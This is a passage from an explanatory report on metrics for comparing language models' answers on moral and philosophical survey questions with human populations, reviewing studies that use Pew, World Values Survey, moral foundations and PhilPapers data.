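The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the model and the population have the same most common answer. On the question about eating animals, omnivorism is the most common answer among both the models and the philosophers, so they count as agreeing completely.

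Majority agreement doesn't depend on the size of the majority. On the death penalty, Gallup's 52% to 39% majority among American adults counts as much as the 75% to 18% majority among philosophers. If seven in every hundred Americans switched from "acceptable" to "wrong", a model that consistently answers "wrong" would go from disagreeing with the public to agreeing with it.

### Total variation distance

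Total variation distance uses the whole split. For two response distributions p and q,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where the sum runs over the answer options. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. On eating animals, the gaps between models and philosophers are 0.03, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.28. They add up to 0.57, and half of that is 0.285. Subtracting the distance from 1 gives about 0.71, which matches the site's score. Put another way, about 29% of the models' answers would have to change for the two splits to match.

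The models' score of 71 is worse than random answering would get. Answers spread evenly over the four options would be 0.23 away from the philosophers and would score 77. A random sample of 39 philosophers from the survey would typically be about 0.10 away from the full results.

A distance is hard to interpret without baselines. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) provides them for a task in which people and models classified passages from debates. The pooled models were 0.49 away from the human annotators, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two groups of annotators and well below the 0.75 between randomised answers and the humans. With broader categories, the models' distance fell to 0.32 and the distance between groups of people to 0.19. Merging categories cannot increase total variation distance, so scores from questions with different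 numbers of options are not directly comparable.

The formula also assumes that each distribution adds up to 1, which raw model probabilities may not do. A model that is about to write "That depends" gives almost no probability to any listed answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that the gaps then add up to about 1, so the distance is about 0.5, a better score than a model gets for confidently giving an answer nobody chose. Further training moved the study's model towards the listed answers, but its average distance was still 0.45. When the researchers instead grouped 100 generated answers to each question, they found that the original model had produced none of the human answers to about 30% of the questions, which gives a distance of 1 on those questions.

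### Wasserstein distance for ordered scales

Total variation distance treats every pair of different answers as equally far apart. Suppose everyone in a country rates divorce 10 ("always justifiable") on the World Values Survey's scale. A model that always answers 9 and a model that always answers 1 are both at a total variation distance of 1 from that country, although the model that answers 9 nearly agrees with it.

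Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, corrects this by measuring how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to produce the other. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) numbers the options 1 to N, leaves out refusals, and divides by N − 1, the largest possible distance. For options in order, this amounts to

W(P, Q) = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of answers at option k or below, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. The model that always answers 9 is now 0.11 away from the country, and the model that always answers 1 is still 1 away.

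The numbering treats all steps between adjacent answers as equal. On Pew's death penalty question, moving from "strongly favor" to "favor" counts as much as moving from "favor" to "oppose", though only the second move changes sides. The measure can also give very different models the same distance. If half of a population answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that always answers 1 and a model that always answers 5 are both 0.5 away.

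Papers differ in how they handle questions whose answers have no natural order. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation distance for the rest. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein distance along with a measure that ignores order and an equal mixture of the two. On eating animals, a researcher could order the three named positions from least to most restrictive, but "other" has no place in that order, so they would have to drop it to use Wasserstein distance.

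### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory and builds on Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which measures how badly q serves as a prediction of p. Kullback-Leibler divergence has an awkward property for surveys. Only two of the 39 models seem to have chosen vegetarianism. If they had chosen something else, the models' share for that answer would be zero and the philosophers' divergence from them would be infinite. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, m = ½(p + q):

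JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Like total variation distance, it ignores the order of the options, so *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) rejects divergences of this kind for opinion scales.

Many researchers take the square root of the divergence and call the result the Jensen-Shannon distance. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) prefers the square root because it is a true metric, which means, among other things, that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) subtracts this distance from 1 to score how similar a model's answers are to those of each country. The abbreviation JSD can mean either quantity.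 The study of German debates uses it for the divergence, while *CultureBank* (2024), which scores models' predictions of different countries' answers, uses it for the distance. On eating animals, the divergence is 0.12 and the distance is 0.35, so the same data could yield a similarity of 88% or 65%, depending on which one is subtracted from 1.

The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had models estimate how groups of people would answer security surveys. Most models looked close to the human respondents when similarity was calculated as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Most looked like poor matches under a score based on chi-square distance, which typically penalizes errors on rarely chosen answers much more heavily.

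### Correlation across questions

The measures so far work on one question at a time, and researchers usually average them over a questionnaire. Correlation instead looks for a pattern across questions. For question j, let xⱼ be the share of a model's replies that approve of something and yⱼ the share of people who do, with x̄ and ȳ as the averages. Then

r = Σ (xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xⱼ − x̄)² · Σ (yⱼ − ȳ)²]

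A correlation of 1 means that the model's approval rises linearly with people's approval, but the levels can still differ. Gallup's 2026 acceptance figures were 62% for gay or lesbian relations, 57% for gambling, 52% for the death penalty and 35% for sex between teenagers. A model that approved of these in 82%, 77%, 72% and 55% of its replies would correlate perfectly with the public while being 20 percentage points more permissive on every item.

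Correlation also depends heavily on which questions are included. A few questions that nearly everyone answers alike, such as whether birth control is acceptable, can produce a high correlation even if the model and the public differ on every contested question. Correlation is most useful for checking whether a model ranks actions as people do, and researchers should report it together with a measure of distance.

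### Dropping the "other" answers

On eating animals, how a researcher treats "other" affects the conclusion more than which of these formulas they use. With "other" included, the models seem slightly less omnivorist than the philosophers (44% to 47%). If the researcher drops "other" and rescales the remaining answers to add up to 100%, omnivorism rises to about 71% among the models and 52% among the philosophers, so the models look far more accepting of meat. Veganism rises from 13% to 21% among the models and from 18% to 20% among the philosophers.

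The table shows how far each set of answers is from the philosophers'. The last two rows are hypothetical and keep "other" as an option.

| Answers compared with the philosophers' | Same top answer? | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 models, "other" kept | Yes | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 39 models, "other" dropped | Yes | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
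| Spread evenly over four options | No single top answer | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| "Omnivorism" every time | Yes | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

Dropping "other" raises the models' overall score for closeness to the philosophers from 71 to 80, even though the gap on omnivorism grows from 3 points to 19. The Wasserstein distance on the three remaining options is only 0.10, which would give a score of 90. The score alone doesn't show the change in the models' apparent position on eating meat.

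Keeping the "other" category can count different answers as the same, because a philosopher's "other" may be a worked-out fourth position while a model's may be a reply that describes several views without committing to any. But dropping the category discards about 15 of the 39 models. A careful study would report the results with and without it.

### How reliable Qualia Garden is

Qualia Garden is a small independent project. Its operator goes by "the gardener", claims to be an AI and one of the minds that the project maps, and names no human owner. Users of the data therefore have no identifiable person or institution to hold responsible for errors, which is a reason to check the figures but not to dismiss them.

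The human percentages pass that check. The published PhilPapers counts are 847 for omnivorism, 467 for vegetarianism, 324 for veganism and 174 for other. These add up to 1,812, more than the roughly 1,764 people who answered the question, because some endorsed more than one view. Dividing each count by 1,812 gives the site's exact figures of 47%, 26%, 18% and 10%. PhilPapers itself reports 48% for omnivorism because it divides by the number of people.

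The site gives the size of its human sample as 1,835, which is too high as a count of people. Bourget and Chalmers report surveying 1,785 philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Double counting probably explains most of the excess, but it would raise the count only to 1,812. The error barely changes the percentages, but it suggests that nobody checked the site's figures closely.

The data on models are weaker. The percentages correspond to 17, 2, 5 and 15 models, which suggests that each model is counted once, under a single answer, but the site asks each model a question only a few times. If a model favoured omnivorism in 60% of its replies and gave some "other" answer in 40%, and the site asked it five times and recorded the more frequent answer, the model would be classified as "other" about a third of the time. The site also pools old and new models, so its 44% doesn't describe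 AI at any particular time. The figures can illustrate the arithmetic and suggest questions for a larger study, but they can't support fine distinctions between models and philosophers.

### Why a set of models is not a population

The philosophers' 47% estimates the share of a profession that holds a view, and Bourget and Chalmers could say whom they had invited. The 39 models do not represent a comparable population, and more careful sampling would not fix this. Companies release several versions of one model, train them on overlapping text and sometimes train one model on another's output. If the site added five more versions of a model that favours omnivorism, the share of models favouring it would rise from 44% to 50% without any model changing its answer. Weighting each model by its number of users would produce a different split again.

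Pooling the choices of several models can also bring them closer to a population than any single model is. In the study of German debates, the four models listed individually were each 0.57 to 0.59 away from the human annotators, while the pooled models were 0.49 away. The models chose differently from one another, so their combined choices varied more like those of a group of people.

A model that answers "omnivorism" every time agrees with the largest group of philosophers, but it is 0.53 away from their distribution, further than random answers would be. Individual philosophers are also far from that distribution. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, builds its human distributions in the usual way, by giving each respondent's chosen answer a probability of 1 and then applying survey weights. If one philosopher's answer is treated as a distribution of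 its own, it is on average 0.67 away from the profession's. Distance from a distribution is therefore a fair test of a model that is supposed to reproduce the range of human opinion, but a poor test of whether one model's stance is common. The share of people who give the same answer is more informative for that purpose.

### Placing a model between two populations

To ask whether a model is nearer to the public or to philosophers, a researcher needs both distances. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* uses a similar comparison to see whether a prompt moves a model towards a country's survey answers. It subtracts the distance after prompting from the distance before, so that a large change in the wrong direction doesn't count as success. The same subtraction can place a model between two groups:

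position = [d(model, public) − d(model, philosophers)] / d(public, philosophers)

With total variation distance, the result runs from −1 at the public's end to +1 at the philosophers' end.

For example, a hypothetical model might call the death penalty acceptable in 30% of its replies and wrong in 70%. Excluding people who gave neither answer, 57% of Gallup's respondents called it acceptable in May 2026, and 19% of philosophers called it permissible. The model is 0.27 from the public and 0.11 from the philosophers, and the two groups are 0.38 apart. Its position is (0.27 − 0.11) / 0.38, or about +0.4, which is on the philosophers' side of the midpoint.

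The position should be reported with the two distances because it can mislead on its own. A model that always condemned the death penalty would score +1, the same as a model that matched the philosophers exactly, although it would be 0.19 away from them and more uniformly opposed than they are. On a question with more than two options, a model can score 0 because it is equally far from both groups, for instance if it always chooses an answer that hardly anyone in either group gave.

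## Model answers compared with public opinion

Two datasets from 2023 set the pattern for comparing models with the public. Santurkar and colleagues built the first, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew had asked its American Trends Panel, on subjects from abortion to automation. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They scored each model as 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of the American public, then repeated the calculation for 60 demographic groups. The models typically differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differed on climate change. The groups whose views the models matched worst included people over 65 and widowed people.

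Training on human feedback moved the models' answers closer to those of American liberals, graduates and people on higher incomes. The untuned models resembled moderates, but this may have been because their answers were nearly random. Later studies using other questions and newer models have also found a lean towards liberals.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They combined 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey to make a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They tested one Anthropic model, and its default answers were most similar, by Jensen-Shannon distance, to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from another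 country moved its answers towards that country's, though sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers.

Neither dataset is mainly about morality. Many of Pew's questions are about the economy, technology or confidence in foreign leaders, so a model's overall score is weak evidence of its position on divorce or the death penalty. Later researchers have relied more on the World Values Survey's questions about morality.

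### Where models fall among the world's countries

Researchers often summarise a country's answers to the World Values Survey on two axes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes one as running from traditional values (religion, authority, national pride, absolute moral rules) to secular values, and the other as running from "survival" (security and conformity) to "self-expression" (autonomy, tolerance and quality of life).

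In mid-2026 The Economist put questions from the survey to 25 leading models and placed them on this map, in an article called *AI models' values are very different from most people's*. According to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that reproduces parts of the article, most models landed in the same quarter of the map as the Western liberal democracies. They were generally further out, which makes them more secular and individualist than nearly any national population. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which scored high on personal freedom but, on the blog's reading of the chart, was more traditional than nearly all countries because it was less critical of religion.

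The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map only partly measures moral opinion. In its usual version, each of the two axes is based on five questions, and only two of the ten, on abortion and homosexuality, ask for a moral judgment. Others ask how happy respondents are or whether they would sign a petition, and it is unclear what a model's answers to those could mean.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested a single model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025. The study took the 55 survey questions on which countries disagree most, asked the model each one five times, and compared its answers with national averages from up to 90 countries. The model's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and most weakly with those of Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28). The United States came 14th, at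 0.77. The margins of error for Germany and the United States overlap, so the order among the top countries is uncertain, but the gap between that group and Pakistan or Libya is clear. A smaller Claude model gave nearly the same answers.

Sonnet 4 scored 1.88 on the self-expression axis, just above Denmark, the highest-scoring country, at 1.87. It scored 0.44 on the secular axis, close to Germany's 0.41 and typical of northern Europe. The models The Economist tested generally looked more extreme than that. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can decline questions about faith. Sonnet 4 never gave a usable answer on whether it believed in heaven, so that question could not raise its secular score.

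Pourdavood reports that on 31 of 47 questions the model's answer lay outside the range of national averages. Comparing one respondent with averages exaggerates how unusual those answers are. For example, one question asks whether people would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, with an objection coded as 1 and no objection as 2. Sonnet 4 scored 2 and the highest national average was 1.64, so the model counts as more tolerant than all 90 countries. But an average of 1.64 means that 64% of people in that country gave the same answer as the model, and each of them would also count as more tolerant than every country. The finding shows that the model gives the answer at one end of the scale nearly every time, not that few people agree with it.

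In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. They tested the models on the survey's 19 questions about whether an action is justifiable, and on a questionnaire about moral values. They asked every question 20 times and compared the average answers with those of individual people. On the 19 survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1, and this gap differed by only 0.03 between Chinese and American models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap slightly.

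Haslett and colleagues rescaled the answers before comparing them, so that each person and each model had the same average rating. As with a correlation, a model could therefore match Americans while being more permissive throughout. The study also compared the models with only two populations, so its finding that they were more like Americans than Chinese people is compatible with Pourdavood's finding that one of the models' closest matches may be in northern Europe. The main survey comparison left out five models because they refused some questions, such as the one on abortion, all 20 times.

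### Permissive about sex, strict about harm

Models differ from the world's public in opposite directions, which an overall score does not show. The clearest examples are Pourdavood's results for four actions that respondents rate from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

| Action | Claude Sonnet 4 | Lowest national average | Highest national average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 10 | 1.1 | 9.0 |
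| Sex before marriage | 10 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Death penalty | 1 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Parents beating children | 1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

On the first two, which concern sex, the model is more permissive than the average person in every country surveyed, but it is stricter on the other two, which concern punishment.

Haslett and colleagues found a similar division when they removed one question at a time to see which ones made the models look American. On the four most influential questions, the models differed from Chinese respondents in the same direction as Americans did. They rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and saw less justification for corporal punishment of children and for claiming government benefits one isn't entitled to. Abortion and divorce had smaller effects, in the same direction as homosexuality. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality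 than the American ones.

Sonnet 4 rated casual sex and prostitution 5, in the middle of the scale, and its ratings of divorce varied between 7 and 10. These figures contradict Pourdavood's statement, in the same paper, that the model took the most permissive position available on every moral question that was not about harm. The model seems to rate sexual relationships between committed adults as fully acceptable and casual or paid sex as less so.

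The line between sexual morality and harm is also open to dispute. Someone who believes that a foetus has a right to life regards abortion as a grave harm, and would not accept that a model which permits it is strict about harm. The same applies to euthanasia. Models appear to be strict specifically about violence or coercion against someone whose interests nobody in the debate disputes, such as a child or a prisoner.

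A model can seem firmer when it picks a number on a survey scale than it does in conversation. Pourdavood rewrote each question as a request for advice, for example from a father whose son had just told him he was gay. Across all replies, including those to users who named a country, 61% set out several views and leaned towards one, while 30% gave a clear instruction. On gender and family, 80% of replies were directive, compared with only 13% on questions about what is justifiable, such as abortion and euthanasia. Sonnet 4 also classified the replies, which could introduce errors, though it agreed with a human reader on 39 of the 40 that both classified.

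Moral foundations theory is another way to test the division. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed it to explain why people disagree about morality. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). In the United States, liberals give the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all the concerns more evenly.

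In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 116 short scenes in which someone does something questionable. For example, a boy laughs at an amputee on the subway, which violates the foundation of care, and a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders, which violates authority. The models rated each act from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong". Kirgis then subtracted the average rating from a sample of American adults, published in a 2015 study, from the models' ratings.

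The models ranked the types of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The largest gap was on loyalty. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty in such scenes often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. That explanation fits the example, but Kirgis did not test it.

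Kirgis's comparison with Americans is useful because much of the gap between models and the world's public on sex and religion could simply be the gap between a rich Western country and everyone else. The figures show that the models also differ from the average American, in the direction of American liberals. Haslett and colleagues, who used a questionnaire covering similar concerns, found evidence of the same tendency. When they left out the questions on loyalty and authority, the models' answers became more similar to people's in both China and the United States.

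The questionnaire is weaker evidence about national differences because it separates Chinese and American respondents poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The models' answers were closer to Americans' by a far larger margin, mainly because of the questions on care, which the models and Americans rated highly and Chinese respondents rated only about average.

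### Whether newer models are further from the public

Kirgis also found that almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the American average than its smaller and older ones. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average than recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

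The trend is only suggestive. Kirgis read it from a two-dimensional plot that compresses the ratings for all the types of wrongdoing, and he had only one human sample for comparison. More capable models are usually also newer, with different post-training, so capability may not be the cause. Some of the older models may also have looked closer to the public only because their ratings were less decisive, since ratings near the middle of the scale resemble the average of people who disagree. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

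*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ACL conference on computational linguistics, compared how people and models prioritise moral statements instead of how they judge each one separately. Thirty-five people and 12 models sorted the same 140 statements from most to least important. The people had to place a fixed number of statements in each of nine columns, so they could not call everything important. The models ranked all 140 in order, and software divided each ranking into the same columns. The study found three typical viewpoints among the people. The most common, shared by 22 of them, centred on empathy and protecting others. Another emphasised civic decency, and the third emphasised liberty with accountability.

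The models' priorities matched these viewpoints poorly. When Zheng and colleagues compared each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it fitted best, the typical correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. On their main measure, which compares how the statements relate to one another, newer models did not consistently do better than older ones. GPT-5.1 scored 0.37 out of a possible 1 at the lowest temperature setting, GPT-3.5 scored 0.28 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.19.

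These figures are hard to interpret as a distance from public opinion. The 35 participants lived in 22 countries, but Zheng and colleagues selected them to reveal a range of viewpoints, not to represent any population. The main measure also depends on how much a model's ranking varies between runs. Two Qwen models that gave the same ranking every time received no score, whatever their priorities were. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its new rankings correlated with its old ones at only 0.10 to 0.30, about as weakly as the models' rankings correlated with people's. A model asked to rank 140 statements at once may not have a stable order of priorities, so the study is better evidence that such rankings are unstable than that models have inhuman priorities.

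### Studies that ask what other people believe

Some of the best-known comparisons with international surveys test a model's predictions of what people believe, although readers often take them as evidence of the model's own views. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) report that models treat behaviour as more morally acceptable, and less disputed between countries, than people do. They took sentences such as "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}", completed each with a favourable and an unfavourable judgement, and measured which version the model gave a higher probability. They then compared the results with the World Values Survey and Pew's 2013 international survey.

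The models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, were GPT-2, from 2019, and small versions of OPT, BLOOM and Qwen. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the average across the 19 World Values Survey topics was −0.58 for people and 0.47 for BLOOM, or about 2.9 and 7.6 on the survey's ten-point scale. The topics include theft, terrorism and wife-beating, so BLOOM's high average is a sign that it was not responding to the meaning of the questions, rather than evidence of liberal views.

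The model and survey scores are also not strictly comparable. A model's score comes from a difference between two probabilities, and zero on that scale may not mean the same as the midpoint of a survey scale. In the survey data, Mohammadi and colleagues replaced "don't know" and missing answers with 0 before averaging, although the lowest real answer is 1, "never justifiable". This treats those answers as harsher than "never justifiable" and makes people look somewhat less accepting than they are.

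*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, covers larger models. GPT-4o's scores for each country and topic had a correlation of 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with the Pew data. Many older or smaller models had correlations near or below zero, and Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, reached −0.60 on the Pew data. Averaged over all the models, the errors were largest for political violence, suicide, theft and bribery, and among the smallest for the death penalty and divorce. Weak models worsen the average on the acts that nearly every population condemns, so these errors don't show that current models are lenient about violence. The general claim that today's models rate behaviour as "more acceptable" than people do therefore has little support, and Sonnet 4's answers on punishment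 contradict it.

More capable models still make systematic errors when they predict other countries' moral views. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4o, how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral concerns. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers compared the models' estimates with answers from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's population by age and sex.

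The models overestimated the strength of people's moral concerns in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated concern with equality and purity for most countries. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail and colleagues found the same underestimates when they asked the models in local languages, and a similar pattern with a second theory of morality and data from 63 countries. They also ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. Their human respondents took part online and may be more educated or globally connected than their compatriots. If those respondents also hold more Western views, the models' true errors could be larger than reported.

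Telling Sonnet 4 where a user lived had little effect on the position its advice implied. Pourdavood began each request for advice with a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. Egyptians who asked about a gay son would have received much the same advice as Swedes, whatever the model would have predicted about Egyptian opinion. For the 11 countries with survey data, the advice shifted in only a quarter of cases, and 60% of those shifts were towards the views of the country named. Sonnet 4 was the only model whose own advice was tested in this way.

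### The populations whose answers are closest

The national populations closest to the models in these studies are those of northern Europe and the English-speaking countries. Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand are the closest on Pourdavood's full set of questions, and Denmark is the closest on the two-axis map. A typical model takes the side that is more common in those countries than elsewhere, but does so more uniformly than their people do. Secular, socially liberal Danes would probably be a closer match than Denmark as a whole, but none of these studies compared models with groups of that kind outside the United States.

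The Economist also compared its models with American voters, using questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate, and placed them on one axis for economic issues and another for social ones. According to Why Evolution Is True, all the models were far closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model. The Grok models were more centrist than the others on economic issues but just as liberal on social ones, so Grok's more traditional position on the World Values Survey map seems to reflect its answers on religion more than general conservatism.

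Despite their shared lean, the models disagree on some questions. When The Economist compared models on controversial questions, they all took the same side on same-sex marriage but split over whether schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex. ChatGPT generally agreed, Grok objected, and Claude gave the arguments on each side without choosing. They also differed on whether very rich people usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed, and DeepSeek rejected the statement outright.

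## Model answers compared with the PhilPapers survey

Models have been compared with philosophers less often than with the public, and most of the comparisons with philosophers are small and informal. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, *What does AI believe in?*, an early paper of this kind on PhilArchive, tested four OpenAI models on the 30 questions of the first PhilPapers Survey. That survey covered 931 philosophers at 99 departments in 2009, according to *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). A typical prompt was "Which stance about free will is more persuasive: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?" The models sometimes declined to choose, so they were also asked which stance was "more rationally justified".

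The paper reports that the largest model, text-davinci-003, matched the philosophers on 53% of questions, or on 90% if a missing answer on either side counts as a match. Neither figure shows much about the model's moral views, because the model took no side on moral realism, the main ethical theories or the trolley problem. It took only two positions in moral theory, both in reply to the second prompt: cognitivism, the view that moral judgements can be true or false, and internalism about moral motivation, the view that judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation to avoid it.

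The totals also overstate agreement. The paper names only ten matching answers, a third of the questions, so the 53% probably includes questions on which neither the philosophers nor the model had a clear answer. The paper concludes that more complex models come closer to philosophers because text-davinci-003 scored 90% and the others about 70%, but that measure rewards missing answers, and text-davinci-003 had the most of them. The paper also attributes theism and deontology to the weakest model, text-babbage-001, but both were the first options listed, and that model chose the first option on most questions. The author calls the data speculative and warns that a change of wording can change an answer.

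By January 2025, models would take a side on nearly every question in the survey. The post *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey* asked five models the survey's main questions, using the prompt "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?" The table gives four models' answers on moral theory beside the published results for philosophers. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, deontology by duties and rights, and virtue ethics by the character they express. The experience machine is the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they wanted for the rest of their life.

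| Question | Philosophers, 2020 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral facts | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% | Realism | Realism | Realism | Realism |
| Moral judgement | Cognitivism 69%, non-cognitivism 21% | Cognitivism | Cognitivism | Cognitivism | Cognitivism |
| Moral motivation | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% | Internalism | Internalism | Internalism | Internalism |
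| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | Virtue ethics | Virtue ethics | Consequentialism and deontology | Consequentialism |
| Enter the experience machine? | No 77%, yes 13% | No | No | No | No |

The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, also chose moral realism, but it favoured deontology. The models shown in the table all gave the philosophers' leading answer on four of the five questions. Their agreement is most surprising on moral motivation, because philosophers split almost evenly on that question.

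### Freeborn's 2026 study

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers survey and described the results on his blog, Computational Philosopher. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, his main finding is that most models agree with one another even on questions that divide philosophers. This agreement surprised him because companies market some models, such as Claude and Grok, as having different outlooks.

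In answers from January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 agreed on 31 of the 40 main questions, counting partial matches as differences. Two philosophers picked at random would agree that often only if philosophers typically split about 87% to 13% on each question, and few PhilPapers questions are so one-sided. The seven clearest differences between the models included normative ethics and eating animals, so the models disagreed more on ethics than their overall agreement suggests.

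Freeborn also found that the models, as a group, differed from philosophers on some questions. The models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over omnivorism, and preferred reasons over value as the basic normative concept. Northeastern's summary reports the direction of these differences but not their size. The finding on diet conflicts with Qualia Garden's data, in which omnivorism was the most common answer among 39 models.

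The question about normative concepts is which of them explains the others. Suppose a friend's pain is bad and you have a reason to relieve it. Someone who puts value first thinks you have the reason because the pain is bad. Someone who puts reasons first thinks calling the pain bad just means there are reasons to prevent it or to want it to stop. The two would usually act alike, so this disagreement with philosophers makes little difference to what a model would advise. The models may have picked up the preference from recent English-language moral philosophy, much of which discusses ethics in terms of reasons, though nobody has tested this.

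Third, Freeborn finds that the models' views resemble two clusters of belief, which he calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist". Bayesian rationalists treat beliefs as probabilities to update as evidence arrives, and many of them write on the LessWrong forum. Effective altruists try to work out where money or effort does the most good, and often support work on global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes.

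Showing that a model holds a rationalist cluster of views is harder than showing that it gives a single answer, because philosophers' views cluster too. Shi and Haupt, in a study of models simulating individual philosophers, note that physicalists tend to be atheists. A model that accepts both physicalism and atheism could therefore resemble a rationalist blogger or an ordinary analytic philosopher. Evidence for a rationalist cluster has to come from questions on which rationalists and analytic philosophers differ.

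In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Among philosophers, 39% would take both boxes and 31% only the closed one. LessWrong's best-known writers defend taking one box, and so did four of the five models in January 2025. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post on the correlations between answers, one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing in only 17 groups of philosophers who shared some other view. Virtue ethicists were one of those groups, with 112 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers. The combination of one-boxing and virtue ethics, which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both chose, is therefore not distinctively rationalist.

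There is some independent evidence that models resemble effective altruists. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test of seven models in ten configurations on 9 May 2026. The author asked the models where they would give some money and found their answers strongly typical of effective altruism. When the author asked, "What are the best jobs for a person to take, morally speaking?", models usually gave no concrete advice. When the author added, "People disagree, but pick an answer using your best judgment," their answers were even more typical of effective altruism than those about money.

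The author recorded whether each answer mentioned effective global health charities, animal welfare or catastrophic risks such as those from AI. Someone who had never heard of effective altruism might also recommend a cheap, well-tested malaria charity. The test is therefore good evidence that models recommend the movement's favourite causes, but weaker evidence that they accept its philosophy.

### Moral realism and the ethical theories

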